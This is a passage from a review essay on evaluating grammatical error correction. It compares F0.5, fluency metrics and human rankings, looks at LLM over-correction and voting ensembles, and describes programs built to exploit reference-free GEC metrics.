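| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granska | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Translation system | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Human, fluent | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Human, free | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

GPT-3 came close to the human rewrites on grammaticality and fluency, but it preserved meaning no better than the older systems. The annotator found a moderate or substantial change of meaning in 28 of its 192 sentences, compared with 24 for Granska, 32 for the translation system and four or five for the human versions. Granska changed the meaning almost as often as GPT-3, which is surprising because it makes far fewer edits.

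The human rewrites show that a large change can preserve the meaning, but comparing them with the systems' output isn't quite fair. The human writers worked from a minimal correction by someone who had seen the whole text, while the systems saw one sentence at a time. Östling and colleagues judged that 8 of GPT-3's 28 failures involved sentences that nobody could interpret reliably without more context.

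GPT-3's advantage was largest at the intermediate level, where the learners' sentences had the most errors. There it averaged 3.4 for fluency, compared with 2.3 for Granska. At the advanced level, the averages were 3.7 and 3.2. This fits the idea that local repairs are enough for a good writer's text but not for one with many overlapping problems.

The annotator also edited every output until it was as good as a native writer's version. Of the three systems' outputs, GPT-3's needed the least further editing, even though GPT-3 had changed the learners' text the most. The human versions needed less than half as much editing as GPT-3's. A single co-author of the paper did nearly all of this rating and editing. Two annotators had agreed well in a second trial round, but it covered only ten sentences.

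### When people would rather keep the original

The preference for bolder correction seems to depend on how much is wrong with the text. In 2019, Napoles, Nădejde and Tetreault, in *Enabling Robust Grammatical Error Correction in New Domains*, compared six systems on two kinds of learner writing and on two kinds of text written mostly by native speakers. Eight crowdworkers rated each correction on a slider from 0 (garbled) to 100 (perfect). The system that changed the most sentences was a Transformer, the type of neural network that now underlies large language models:

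| Version | Learner exam essays | CoNLL-2014 essays | Wikipedia | Yahoo Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human correction | 83.4 | 79.9 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| Best system | 77.0 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Transformer | 73.9 | 75.6 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| Uncorrected text | 68.1 | 70.2 | 75.9 | 75.1 |

The Transformer clearly improved the learners' essays but made the native speakers' writing worse. Across the four kinds of text, it changed the meaning of 3.7% of sentences, more than any other system. Some of its changes deleted or replaced names and rare words, which are common on Wikipedia.

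On Wikipedia, though, the human correctors changed 81% of the sentences and got the highest rating, while the Transformer changed 85% and got the lowest of any system. So the number of sentences changed doesn't explain the low rating. A sentence with few errors has little to fix and many good parts that a system can make worse, and the Transformer wasn't accurate enough to avoid damaging them.

### Do the findings hold for newer models?

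Today's language models write much better than the Transformer of 2019 or GPT-3.5, so older rankings may understate how much people like rewrites from newer models. Newer human evidence is sparse. While developing their own metric, Ryu and colleagues had four people compare 100 pairs of corrections. The pool included rewrites by GPT-4o, which was instructed to make the sentence sound natural and preserve its meaning.

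At least three of the four people agreed on a winner in only 50 of the pairs. Twelve of those 50 compared a rewrite with another kind of correction, and people preferred the rewrite in ten of them. If people had no preference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. The preference for rewrites agrees with SEEDA, but twelve pairs is a tiny sample, and it excludes every pair on which people were divided.

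Labib and colleagues also used GPT-4o, but they first fine-tuned it on corrected learner writing. That raised its F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development set from 45.9 to 66.0, largely by teaching it to correct as the annotators do. Nobody in that study rated corrections from the untuned GPT-4o, though they would have been a better test of free rewriting.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. There seems to be no published human ranking of grammar corrections that includes the leading models of 2025 or 2026, even though these models are the most able to rewrite a learner's sentence well. A new round of SEEDA-style judgments of their corrections would be cheap by the standards of the field. The crowdworkers' ranking of the CoNLL-2014 systems in 2016 took 32 hours and cost about $140.

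## Does pushing the score higher make the sentences worse?

The human rankings in SEEDA compare systems that differ in training data, size and design. A system with a high F0.5 and a low human rank may be worse for any of those reasons, so the rankings can't show that tuning for F0.5 made it worse. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score past the point where the goal it stands for starts to suffer. To show it, a researcher would have to tune the same systems harder for F0.5, test them on the same source sentences, and find a drop in some other measure of quality.

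Tuning a single setting, such as a minimum number of votes, can raise F0.5 only up to a point. F0.5 drops once the minimum is too strict, as it did between three and four votes for Tarnavskyi and colleagues' four taggers. Over-optimisation would occur if F0.5 peaked at a stricter setting than the one where sentences read best. For example, if sentences read best at two votes and F0.5 was highest at three, a developer tuning for F0.5 would choose three and get worse sentences.

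No published study seems to have varied such a setting and had people rate how natural the sentences are. The closest study compares seven systems with a vote among them.

### Seven systems and their own vote

Omelianchuk and colleagues released the outputs of their majority vote and of the seven systems in it. Labib and colleagues have since published GLEU, IMPARA and Scribendi scores for those outputs, and *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) added SOME scores. IMPARA, Scribendi and SOME need no reference. The table covers the BEA-2019 development set. It gives the number of edits per 100 edits in the reference, which is recall divided by precision, multiplied by 100.

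| System | F0.5 | Edits | GLEU | SOME | IMPARA | Scribendi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-11B | 58.6 | 84 | 82.3 | 0.846 | 0.763 | 0.493 |
| UL2-20B | 57.7 | 80 | 81.5 | 0.845 | 0.758 | 0.480 |
| Chat-LLaMa-2-7B | 55.3 | 79 | 79.9 | 0.843 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| Chat-LLaMa-2-13B | 56.4 | 77 | 80.3 | 0.843 | 0.755 | 0.495 |
| CTC-Copy | 52.7 | 65 | 77.1 | 0.836 | 0.730 | 0.415 |
| GECToR-2024 | 56.3 | 58 | 76.9 | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.404 |
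| EditScorer | 57.4 | 54 | 75.7 | 0.829 | 0.707 | 0.404 |
| *Average of the seven* | 56.3 | 71 | 79.1 | 0.839 | 0.739 | 0.456 |
| **Majority vote** | 62.9 | 59 | 78.5 | 0.832 | 0.715 | 0.437 |

The vote beats T5-11B by 4.3 points on F0.5 but loses to it on the other four metrics. On CoNLL-2014, the vote also leads on F0.5 (70.3 to 63.1) but trails on GLEU (67.5 to 70.2), IMPARA (0.809 to 0.888) and Scribendi (0.515 to 0.597). Labib and colleagues also report that the vote wins on PT-ERRANT, but that metric is a weighted version of the same edit matching, so it isn't an independent check.

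T5-11B is a demanding comparison because it is the best of the seven on every metric except Scribendi. The vote loses less against the average member. It scores 1,916 out of a possible 4,384 on Scribendi, compared with 1,999 for the average member, and trails by only about half a point on GLEU. Its deficit on SOME is 0.007, which is large relative to the 0.017 gap between the best and worst members.

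Combining systems doesn't have to lower these scores. GRECO, which evaluates complete sentences, scores 0.838 on SOME, 0.737 on IMPARA and 1,951 points on Scribendi, a much smaller drop than the vote's. When GPT-4 chooses one complete output from three of the systems, the result scores higher than T5-11B on GLEU (82.7), IMPARA (0.775) and Scribendi (0.537), but its F0.5 is slightly lower (58.1).

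### Missing repairs or clashing edits?

The vote's lower scores could come from omission, because voting discards some good edits, or from clashes between edits that different systems made.

The number of edits predicts the scores surprisingly well. Sorting the seven systems and the vote by SOME gives the same order as sorting them by how many edits they make, apart from a tie between the two LLaMa models. One can also fit a straight line through the seven members, relating the number of edits to each metric, and check what it predicts for a system that makes 59 edits, as the vote does:

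| Metric | Predicted from the number of edits | Actual score of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOME | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| IMPARA | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Scribendi | 0.412 | 0.437 |
| GLEU | 76.6 | 78.5 |

On SOME and IMPARA, the vote scores as expected for a member that makes equally few edits. On the other two metrics, it scores higher than expected. Fewer edits are therefore enough to explain the drop, without clashes. The line for IMPARA also predicts the score for GPT-4's choice of whole outputs quite closely (0.772 predicted, 0.775 actual).

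The average member makes about 71 edits for every 100 in the reference, and 43 of them match. The vote makes 59, of which 42 match, so nearly all of the 12 edits it leaves out are ones the annotator didn't make either. The loss is more serious compared with T5-11B, because the vote drops about 9 matching edits along with 16 that don't match.

CTC-Copy has fewer edits that match the reference than the vote does (38 against 42) and more that don't (27 against 17), yet it scores higher on SOME and IMPARA. If many of its extra edits are real improvements that the reference happens not to contain, the vote makes its sentences worse by discarding edits like them. The vote does no harm if the extra edits are needless changes that raise the scores on these metrics. Labib and colleagues' judges found about three quarters of GPT-4o's unmatched corrections at least as good as the reference, which gives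 some support to the first explanation. However, GPT-4o is a stronger system than these seven, and an edit that most of them did not propose is more likely to be a bad one.

Concern about missed errors predates this voting method. *Near Human-Level Performance in Grammatical Error Correction with Hybrid Machine Translation (2018)* found that its systems matched human scores by making up for low recall with high precision. It warned that they might miss obvious errors, which would make their output easy to tell from a person's, and called for a human evaluation.

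The straight line doesn't rule out clashes, though. The four members that edit most all write whole sentences, while the three that edit least are edit-based. The line may therefore partly reflect a difference between writing a sentence and assembling one, as the vote does. Clashes may also have lowered the vote's scores while its more accurate edits made up for the damage. GRECO's smaller loss fits either explanation, because GRECO made more edits than the vote (67 to 79 per 100) in all three ways that Omelianchuk and colleagues used it.

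I think omission is the better-supported explanation. It accounts for the size of the drop without further assumptions, and it fits the low rank people gave GECToR-ens in SEEDA when they judged its edits separately.

### Can the other metrics be trusted here?

A drop in SOME or IMPARA matters only if these metrics agree with human judgments. On SEEDA's conventional systems, both agreed closely, and so did GLEU. Scribendi is weaker. In *GEC-METRICS*, a software library for running such metrics, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) found a correlation of only 0.62 between Scribendi's scores and people's whole-sentence judgments of those systems.

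Those systems cover a fairly wide range of quality, while the systems in the vote are close together. When Kobayashi and colleagues tested metrics on groups of four systems with neighbouring human ranks, most of the correlations swung between positive and negative. SOME was the most stable metric. A gap of 0.007 on SOME is therefore only weak evidence of how people would judge the systems.

The metrics also have biases that could produce the drop without any loss of quality:

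- SOME gives only 2% of its weight to preserving the meaning, so a system that edits freely pays almost nothing for changing what the writer meant.
- Scribendi gives an unchanged sentence zero points, even when it was already correct. Untuned GPT-4o, which over-corrects heavily, has the highest Scribendi score in Labib and colleagues' comparison.
- GLEU detects omission well, but it uses the same references as F0.5, so it can't show whether the vote was too cautious about good edits that the reference lacks.

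Labib and colleagues describe IMPARA, by contrast, as biased towards minimal edits. That bias should help a cautious vote, so the vote's loss on IMPARA is harder to dismiss.

SEEDA allows one direct check because it includes human judgments of a voting ensemble, GECToR-ens. Ryu and colleagues found that SOME ranks the ensemble last of 14 versions, only one or two places lower than people did. The nearest single model, GECToR-BERT, comes from an earlier paper and wasn't part of the ensemble, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

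### What language models say about the vote

If clashes were the main problem, a judge should like the vote's edits but not its sentences. Goto and colleagues had language models score corrections of the first 400 sentences from 1 to 5. In one version the model received the corrected sentences, and in the other it received lists of edits. The researchers converted the results into TrueSkill ratings (the averages are computed from the individual ratings):

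| Judge | Sentences: average member | Sentences: vote | Edits: average member | Edits: vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.009 | −0.017 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings have exactly this pattern. The vote comes ahead of all seven members on edits, but behind four of them on whole sentences.

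The other two judges don't show the same lead on edits, and only a few of the many other models that Goto and colleagues tried do. GPT-4o-mini is also a poor judge of edits. In the *GEC-METRICS* comparison, its edit-based scores had a correlation of 0.31 with people's edit judgments, and it chose the same correction as people in 54% of pairs, barely better than chance. I wouldn't put much weight on GPT-4o-mini's result, although it is what one would expect from incoherence.

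### Raising F0.5 without making the sentences worse

A higher F0.5 often goes with better sentences. Labib and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on corrected learner writing, which raised its F0.5 from 48.3 to 64.2. Its GLEU score also rose from 73.5 to 82.8, its IMPARA score from 0.712 to 0.771, and its Scribendi score from 0.471 to 0.499. The same fine-tuning improved GPT-4o on every metric except Scribendi, which fell from 0.684 to 0.519.

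Fine-tuning changes which corrections a model makes, whereas voting can only choose among existing corrections. This is probably why fine-tuning can raise every score, while voting raises F0.5 but lowers some of the others. If pushing F0.5 higher makes the sentences worse, most of the damage should come from filtering corrections by vote.

There is also evidence that F0.5 can agree closely with human judgment. Östling and colleagues describe a 2022 evaluation by Náplava and colleagues of Czech systems, in which M2 and a Czech version of ERRANT had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with human rankings. Ranking those systems by F0.5 would have ordered them much as people did. But the evaluation compared different systems, so it can't show what happens when one system is tuned harder.

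*Reaching Human-level Performance in Automatic Grammatical Error Correction (2018)* comes closer to the right design, but the change it tests lowered the score instead of raising it. It describes running a sentence through a model that writes from right to left and then one that writes from left to right, so that the second can catch what the first missed. Recall rose for most types of error, but precision on CoNLL-2014 fell from 74.12 to 68.45, and F0.5 fell too. Human ratings of the sentences before and after the extra pass could have shown whether the version with the lower F0.5 read better.

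### The experiment that would settle it

The seven systems' outputs are public, so a researcher could rerun the vote with every minimum from one vote to seven without training anything. Native speakers would then rate the results for naturalness without knowing which setting produced each sentence. They should also record remaining errors, needless changes and changes of meaning, since a single overall rating would hide the trade-off. *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System? (2023)* similarly assessed fluency, over-correction and under-correction separately, but for three different systems. If naturalness peaked at a lower minimum than F0.5 did, that would be over-optimisation.

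The same data could separate omission from incoherence. For each fault in a voted sentence, the researcher would check whether it also appears in the source or in any of the seven outputs. A fault that was already in the source was left uncorrected, while one that appears in none of these texts must come from combining edits. Half-finished corrections, such as changing "in the night" to "at the night", would need their own category, because the vote has both left out an edit and created a new fault.

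It would be worth including the extreme case as well. Omelianchuk and colleagues built two "oracles", programs that look at the reference before choosing and so mark the limit of what the seven systems could achieve:

| Oracle | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps only edits that match the reference | 100.0 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| Picks the best whole output | 79.6 | 60.2 | 74.7 |

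The first oracle scores much higher on F0.5 even though it makes slightly fewer of the annotator's edits. It makes no edit that the annotator would reject, but it leaves out 42% of the edits the annotator made. If readers still preferred the second oracle's sentences, that would be strong evidence that pushing F0.5 higher can make sentences worse.

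## When is precision worth the loss of naturalness?

Even if tuning for F0.5 makes some sentences less natural, the trade may be worthwhile for some users. The case for precision is that a wrong correction misleads a learner, an unneeded rewrite hides what was wrong, and a writer's own wording is worth keeping.

### Do wrong corrections mislead learners?

*Evaluating performance of grammatical error detection to maximize learning effect* (Nagata and Nakatani, 2010) tested the first claim on Japanese college students. Each student wrote up to ten short essays. After each one, a program marked suspected errors in articles and noun number in red, without suggesting replacements, and the student had 15 minutes to rewrite.

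One group got marks from the program at the setting with the best F1. A second group got marks from the same program at a stricter setting, where 72% of the marks were right but they covered only 25% of the errors. A native speaker marked the essays of a third group, and a fourth got no marks. Nagata and Nakatani then fitted a curve to the students' error rates and estimated how many essays it would take to halve the average starting rate of 32%:

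| Feedback | Students | Essays needed to halve the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native speaker | 4 | 16 |
| Program, strict setting | 6 | 18 |
| None | 5 | 29 |
| Program, best F1 setting | 7 | 47 |

Taken at face value, the less precise feedback was worse than none, possibly because false marks confused or discouraged the students. But the groups were tiny, and nobody wrote more than ten essays, so all four estimates are extrapolations. Later evidence doesn't help much. In *Exploring learning effect thresholds in English Writing to maximize learning effect*, Nagata reports that a project from 2014 to 2018 found no significant differences between the experimental conditions. Nagata blamed the correction system, which handled the students' varied errors and unnatural expressions poorly.

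Park and colleagues argue instead that a tool for students needs high recall, because feedback is supposed to make students aware of their mistakes.

Low precision isn't always misleading either, because F0.5 also penalises good edits that the annotator didn't make, and those tell the student nothing false.

The risk also varies by type of error. Labib and colleagues report that their fine-tuned GPT-4o had a false insertion rate of 6.7% on spelling but 52.9% on missing adjectives. A cautious tool for learners could show nearly all of its spelling corrections and hold back most of the adjectives it suggests adding.

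### Does a rewrite hide the mistake?

Karpo and Chernodub give the usual reason for minimal edits in education, which is that the learner should be able to see and revise their own errors. Masciolini, Caines and colleagues (2025), in *The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL*, corrected a learner's letter in both styles:

| Learner | Minimal correction | Fluent correction |
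| --- | --- | --- |
| I wish you will well soon. | I hope you will be well soon. | I hope you will get better soon. |
| how many weeks are you in the bed? | how many weeks are you in bed? | how many weeks have you been in bed? |

The first row supports the claim. The minimal correction shows that the learner left out "be", while the fluent one replaces "well" with "get better", so the learner may conclude that "well" was the mistake.

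In the second row, by contrast, the minimal correction removes "the" but keeps "are", although English needs "have you been" for a stay that isn't over. A learner who trusts the correction will assume the tense was fine. Leaving an error unmarked can mislead too, but F0.5 penalizes it less than a wrong correction.

Nagata and Nakatani expected incomplete feedback to help students by making them look for the remaining errors themselves, but the native speaker's more complete feedback worked slightly better. They also cite a 1986 study by Robb and colleagues in which the most detailed feedback, which marked and corrected each error, did not necessarily teach the most. Neither study directly compares minimal with fluent corrections. A tool could avoid the choice by showing the minimal correction first and offering the fluent one as a suggestion.

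### Is the writer's own wording worth keeping?

The evidence that language models overwrite a writer's style is fairly strong. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 300 personal narratives. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice made the changes smaller, but the text still changed in largely the same direction. The instruction did more to limit what the models added than what they removed, so contractions and first-person wording still tended to disappear.

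*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found 50% fewer pronouns in essays that people wrote with a language model than in essays they wrote alone. When people revised essays themselves, the frequency of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

Both studies concern revision in general, and a request to fix the grammar should do less damage. The claim also assumes that the writer chose the wording, which is mostly true of a native speaker telling a personal story. But a learner may have written "how many weeks are you in bed" only because they didn't know the alternative. In the ranking studies, people usually preferred fluent corrections of learners' sentences. A learner applying for a job may want the sentence a native speaker would write, even if it keeps little of the original.

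### How much do language models over-correct?

The problem was already obvious in 2023, when *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* described asking GPT-3.5 to correct the BEA-2019 test set while keeping the sentence structure as far as possible. GPT-3.5 had a recall of 70.5, compared with 67.0 for T5-large, a conventional system, but its precision was 32.1, compared with 73.4. For every 100 edits in the reference, GPT-3.5 made about 149 edits that matched none of them, while T5-large made about 24.

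Three postgraduate students then compared GPT-3.5 with three other systems on 150 sentences from CoNLL-2014. They found that GPT-3.5's output was the most fluent and had the fewest remaining errors, but also the most over-correction. Their definition of over-correction included good changes that went beyond the reference, so the count doesn't show how much harm the extra edits did.

The seven newer models that Karpo and Chernodub tested often had precision below 45% when simply asked to fix grammar and spelling. Telling them to make minimal edits raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of them and barely changed it for Claude Opus 4.6. This instruction also lowered recall by 6 to 22 points.

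Getting a high F0.5 from a model that writes well meant limiting what it corrected. Claude Opus 4.6 refined their best prompt by proposing changes one at a time, and the procedure kept a change only if it raised F0.5 on the development set. For the proprietary models, this rejected most proposals aimed at raising recall. The version that brought Gemini 3.1-Pro close to the best fine-tuned single model had dropped the open-ended categories of word choice from the list of things to fix, even though word choice accounts for much of the difference between a grammatical sentence and a natural one.

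Error-free text gives a cleaner measure of overcorrection, because every edit to it is unnecessary. *CLFEC* (2026) measures this in Chinese professional writing. DeepSeek-V3.2, in a setup that first retrieves reference material, made 1.15 edits per 100 characters of error-free text, while passages containing both language and factual errors needed only 0.72. An agent-based setup reduced the rate on error-free text to 0.39.

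Reducing over-correction doesn't always lower recall much. *Encode Errors* (2026) describes a better way to choose the worked examples in a prompt. On a Romanian test set, the method cut Llama 3.1's unmatched edits from 1,603 to 1,153, while the number of matching edits rose slightly.

### Eight outputs and a vote

Goto and colleagues reduce over-correction by generating eight outputs from one model and voting on the edits. The prompt contains four worked examples, and the outputs differ because the model samples words with some randomness. The model needs no extra training.

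They tested the method on nine datasets in seven languages. The table compares it with a single output in which the model always takes the most probable next word. CWEB-G consists of web text with few errors, and BEA-2019 consists mostly of learners' essays. The cells give precision / recall / F0.5:

| Test set | Model | Single output | Vote | Minimum votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CWEB-G | Gemma 2 | 29.4 / 63.9 / 33.0 | 40.8 / 52.1 / 42.7 | 8 |
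| CWEB-G | Llama 3.1 | 19.8 / 61.5 / 22.9 | 37.9 / 33.1 / 36.9 | 8 |
| CWEB-G | Qwen3 | 36.0 / 53.5 / 38.5 | 42.0 / 46.8 / 42.9 | 8 |
| BEA-2019 | Gemma 2 | 58.4 / 64.4 / 59.5 | 65.0 / 60.3 / 64.0 | 8 |
| BEA-2019 | Llama 3.1 | 52.3 / 61.6 / 54.0 | 66.9 / 51.5 / 63.1 | 6 |
| BEA-2019 | Qwen3 | 54.8 / 62.9 / 56.3 | 73.8 / 53.7 / 68.7 | 7 |

Llama 3.1 changes the most on CWEB-G. For every 100 edits in the reference, its single output contained about 249 unmatched edits, and the vote reduced that to 54. Matching edits fell from about 62 to 33, so the vote removed roughly seven unmatched edits for each matching one it lost.

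Some of what the vote removed was probably junk. In one example, Llama's single output continued after the corrected sentence with unrelated text, which no user would want at any level of strictness. On JFLEG, the dataset with fluency edits, requiring only three votes raised Llama's GLEU score from 36.2 to 58.5, which suggests that stray text was common. Gemma 2's GLEU score barely changed (62.6 to 62.8), so its CWEB-G result is probably a better guide to the trade-off. For every 100 edits in the CWEB-G reference, the vote removed about 78 edits that didn't match the reference and 12 that did.

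The method also raised average F0.5 over ten prompts for Gemma 2 from 27.7 to 36.2 on the CWEB-G development set, and the choice of prompt mattered a little less. Generating more than eight outputs gave little further improvement. A version of Llama 2 already fine-tuned to avoid over-correction gained nothing on CWEB-G.

In the other six languages, the benefit depended partly on how much correction the text needed. The table gives the change from a single output to the vote, in GLEU for Hindi and Romanian and F0.5 for the rest. The second column is the average number of word changes between a source sentence and its reference:

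| Language | Word changes needed | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 0.92 | +7.1 | +10.9 | +4.6 |
| Ukrainian | 0.99 | +2.2 | +12.8 | +2.2 |
| Korean | 2.08 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −2.4 |
| Romanian | 2.25 | −0.7 | +7.2 | −14.7 |
| Czech | 2.32 | +4.8 | +10.8 | +4.3 |
| German | 2.83 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −6.8 |

Voting helped all three models on the two datasets that needed the least correction and hurt all three on the one that needed the most. The Czech results don't fit this pattern, and Goto and colleagues have no firm explanation for why. They also leave the problem of under-correction to others, and nobody rated how naturally the voted sentences read.

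### The right strictness depends on the text and the user

The best minimum number of votes was eight on CWEB-G and one to three on JFLEG. This suggests that a text with few errors needs a stricter setting than one that needs a lot of rewriting.

The user matters as well. Suppose a good edit is worth b to someone and a bad one costs them c. If an edit has probability p of being good, making it pays off on average when:

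> p > c / (b + c)

An author checking a finished article might mind a bad edit three times as much as they value a good one, and should want only edits that are at least 75% likely to be good. A learner about to go over the text with a teacher might have the opposite preference, which would lower the cut-off to 25%.

F0.5 sets its cut-off without using either number. Under the threshold rule, the cut-off is about 30% at Llama's voted score on CWEB-G and about 55% at Qwen3's on BEA-2019. So maximising F0.5 means accepting less certain edits on the web text, where over-correction is the bigger danger. Even when all eight votes were required, 62% of the edits Llama kept on CWEB-G matched nothing in the reference. Some of those edits may be fine, but the careful author would probably want a stricter setting than the one that maximises F0.5.

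The same problem comes up when choosing between systems. Tian and colleagues defend their Chinese model's low recall as deliberate, because they are correcting native speakers' text. For every 100 edits in the reference, their model makes about 36 that match and 27 that don't. A rival system, ScholarGEC, makes about 59 that match and 72 that don't. Tian's model scores higher on F0.5, at 51.0 to 47.4, but ScholarGEC scores higher on F1, at 51.2 to 43.9. Which system is better depends on who has to deal with ScholarGEC's 72 unmatched edits.

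### Separate tracks for minimal and fluent correction

Some competitions now treat minimal and fluent correction as different tasks. *The UNLP 2023 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction for Ukrainian* (Syvokon and Romanyshyn, 2023) describes one track for grammar, spelling and punctuation and another that added fluency. Fluency errors included phrases translated too literally from another language, needless repetition and anything else that sounds unnatural to a native speaker. The organisers separated the tracks because fluency errors are more subjective and harder to correct. Including them raised the number of annotated corrections in the test set from 1,081 to 1,423.

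However, both tracks used F0.5, and the top two entries in the fluency track were nearly tied:

| Entry | Matching edits | Unmatched edits | Missed edits | F0.5 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pravopysnyk | 580 | 153 | 742 | 68.17 | 56.4 |
| QC-NLP | 735 | 269 | 646 | 68.09 | 61.6 |

Pravopysnyk won although it made 155 fewer of the annotators' corrections. Adding fluency edits to the references changes what counts as a match, but the score still rewards caution.

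MultiGEC-2025, a competition that Masciolini and colleagues organised, also used a different score for each track. It covered whole texts in twelve European languages, and ranked systems by F0.5 in the minimal track and by Scribendi in the fluency track. Scribendi gives a correction a point if a language model finds the new text more predictable than the original, and takes a point away if the text becomes less predictable or changes too much. The organisers acknowledge that a system could get full marks by making each text slightly more fluent without fixing all its errors.

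The same team won both tracks. *UAM-CSI at MultiGEC-2025* describes its entry as a single Gemma 2 model with two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one for each track. The team trained the minimal version on one reference correction per text and the fluent version on all available references. So a developer can offer both kinds of correction without building two systems.

Masciolini and colleagues also read some of the output themselves. They found that the minimal version left in a few too many errors, while the fluent version worked better overall but sometimes over-corrected, for example in Italian. However, they read only six texts and chose ones that needed heavy correction, which should favor a freer system.

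## What happens when fluency becomes the target instead?

Most fluency scores agree fairly well with human judgments as long as every system being scored is designed to correct the text. But Goto and colleagues built programs that were not designed to correct anything, and these outscored the best real systems.

### Overlap with a human correction

GLEU, the oldest of these scores, compares word sequences instead of edits. Klinger, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation in *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction*. For each sequence length from one to four words, GLEU counts the sequences in the output that also appear in the reference, subtracts those wrongly kept from the source, and divides by the number of sequences in the output. It then averages the results over the four lengths and lowers the score if the output is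 shorter than the reference.

Suppose the source is "He watches TV in the night" and the reference is "He watches TV at night". For sequences of two words, the scores are as follows (a negative total counts as zero):

| Output ends in | In the reference | Wrongly kept from the source | All sequences | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in the night | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| at the night | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.40 |
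| during the night | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| at night | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |

"During the night" is good English, but it scores half as much as the partly corrected "at the night", which shares "TV at" with the reference. The ranking is the same at the other sequence lengths. GLEU therefore rewards a fluent sentence only if the annotator chose similar words.

With several references, GLEU normally averages the scores, so adding a good but very different reference can lower the score of an output that exactly matches another reference. Klinger and colleagues describe alternatives, such as keeping only the best score or pooling the word sequences from all references, but they didn't compare the results with human judgments.

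### Scores that need no reference

SOME replaces the reference with three neural networks, which its developers trained on people's ratings of grammaticality, fluency and preservation of meaning:

> SOME = 0.55 × grammaticality + 0.43 × fluency + 0.02 × meaning

In SOME, only the meaning network receives the source sentence, so 98% of the weight is on ratings of the output alone. A rise of 0.01 in fluency offsets a drop of 0.215 in meaning. This matters because, as Ryu and colleagues found, the fluency and meaning scores have a strong negative correlation across systems.

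Scribendi measures predictability by perplexity under GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Perplexity is low when the model assigns a text high probability. A correction gets its point if its perplexity is lower than the source's and its similarity to the source is above 0.8 on one of two measures of surface overlap. The size of the drop in perplexity does not affect the point.

IMPARA uses a neural network to estimate output quality. A second network compares the output with the source, and IMPARA gives a score of 0 if their similarity is below a threshold, usually 0.9. The quality network was trained on paired versions of the same sentence. To decide which version was better, its developers measured how much each edit changed the network's representation of the sentence.

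SOME and IMPARA agree even more closely with people on SEEDA when researchers use the metrics' scores to rank systems by head-to-head results, as human studies do, instead of taking the usual average over all sentences. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) tested this change. With the two fluent versions included, IMPARA's correlation with people's whole-sentence judgments rose from 0.887 to 0.975, and SOME's from 0.931 to 0.971. GLEU's fell from 0.155 to 0.017.

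### Language models as judges

A language model can also rate corrections directly. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction*, asked GPT-4 to score several corrections of a sentence from 1 to 5. GPT-4 agreed with people on 79.8% of pairs in SEEDA's edit-based judgments. Agreement rose to 83.1% when the prompt emphasised fluency, 81.3% when it emphasised meaning and 80.7% when it emphasised grammaticality.

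Weaker models did much worse, especially on rewrites. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.878 with people's edit-based ranking of the conventional systems, but at only 0.302 once the two fluent versions were included. The choice of model and prompt still matters with newer models. With Ryu and colleagues' own prompts, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people on about 74% of the same kind of pairs.

### One sentence for every input

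Goto and colleagues wrote a separate program to exploit each metric and compared it with ten real systems, including the majority vote and its seven members. The scores are for the BEA-2019 development set, where the maximum on Scribendi is 4,384:

| Metric | What the program does | Program's score | Best real system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOME | Returns one fixed sentence for every input | 1.013 | 0.846 |
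| Scribendi | Replaces one word to lower the perplexity | 4,179 | 2,200 |
| IMPARA | Returns a similar sentence from a large collection | 0.911 | 0.763 |

To find the sentence for SOME, they scored more than 1.1 million corrected sentences for grammaticality and fluency and picked the best one, "The weather is mild." For the input "You will be interesting in this job?", this sentence got a meaning score of only 0.431, but a perfect 1 would have added just 0.011 to the total. The total can exceed 1 because the networks' ratings aren't restricted to the intended range.

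The program for Scribendi changed the same input to "What will be interesting in this job?" The new question is grammatical, but it isn't the one the learner was asking. Perplexity fell 1.5%, from 225.19 to 221.81, which was enough for a full point.

For IMPARA, the program searched about 3.6 million sentences for the 256 most similar to the input and returned the one with the highest estimated quality. Here it returned "I hope it will be a suitable job for me," which had a similarity to the input of 0.902, just above the threshold. Goto and colleagues also got undeservedly high ratings from most of the language models they tested as judges.

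The experiment shows that a metric can closely match human judgments of real systems and still give its highest score to a useless one. It doesn't show that ordinary tuning for fluency produces nonsense, because the programs' designers knew exactly how each score works and none of the real systems behaves like those programs.

### Averaging over several metrics

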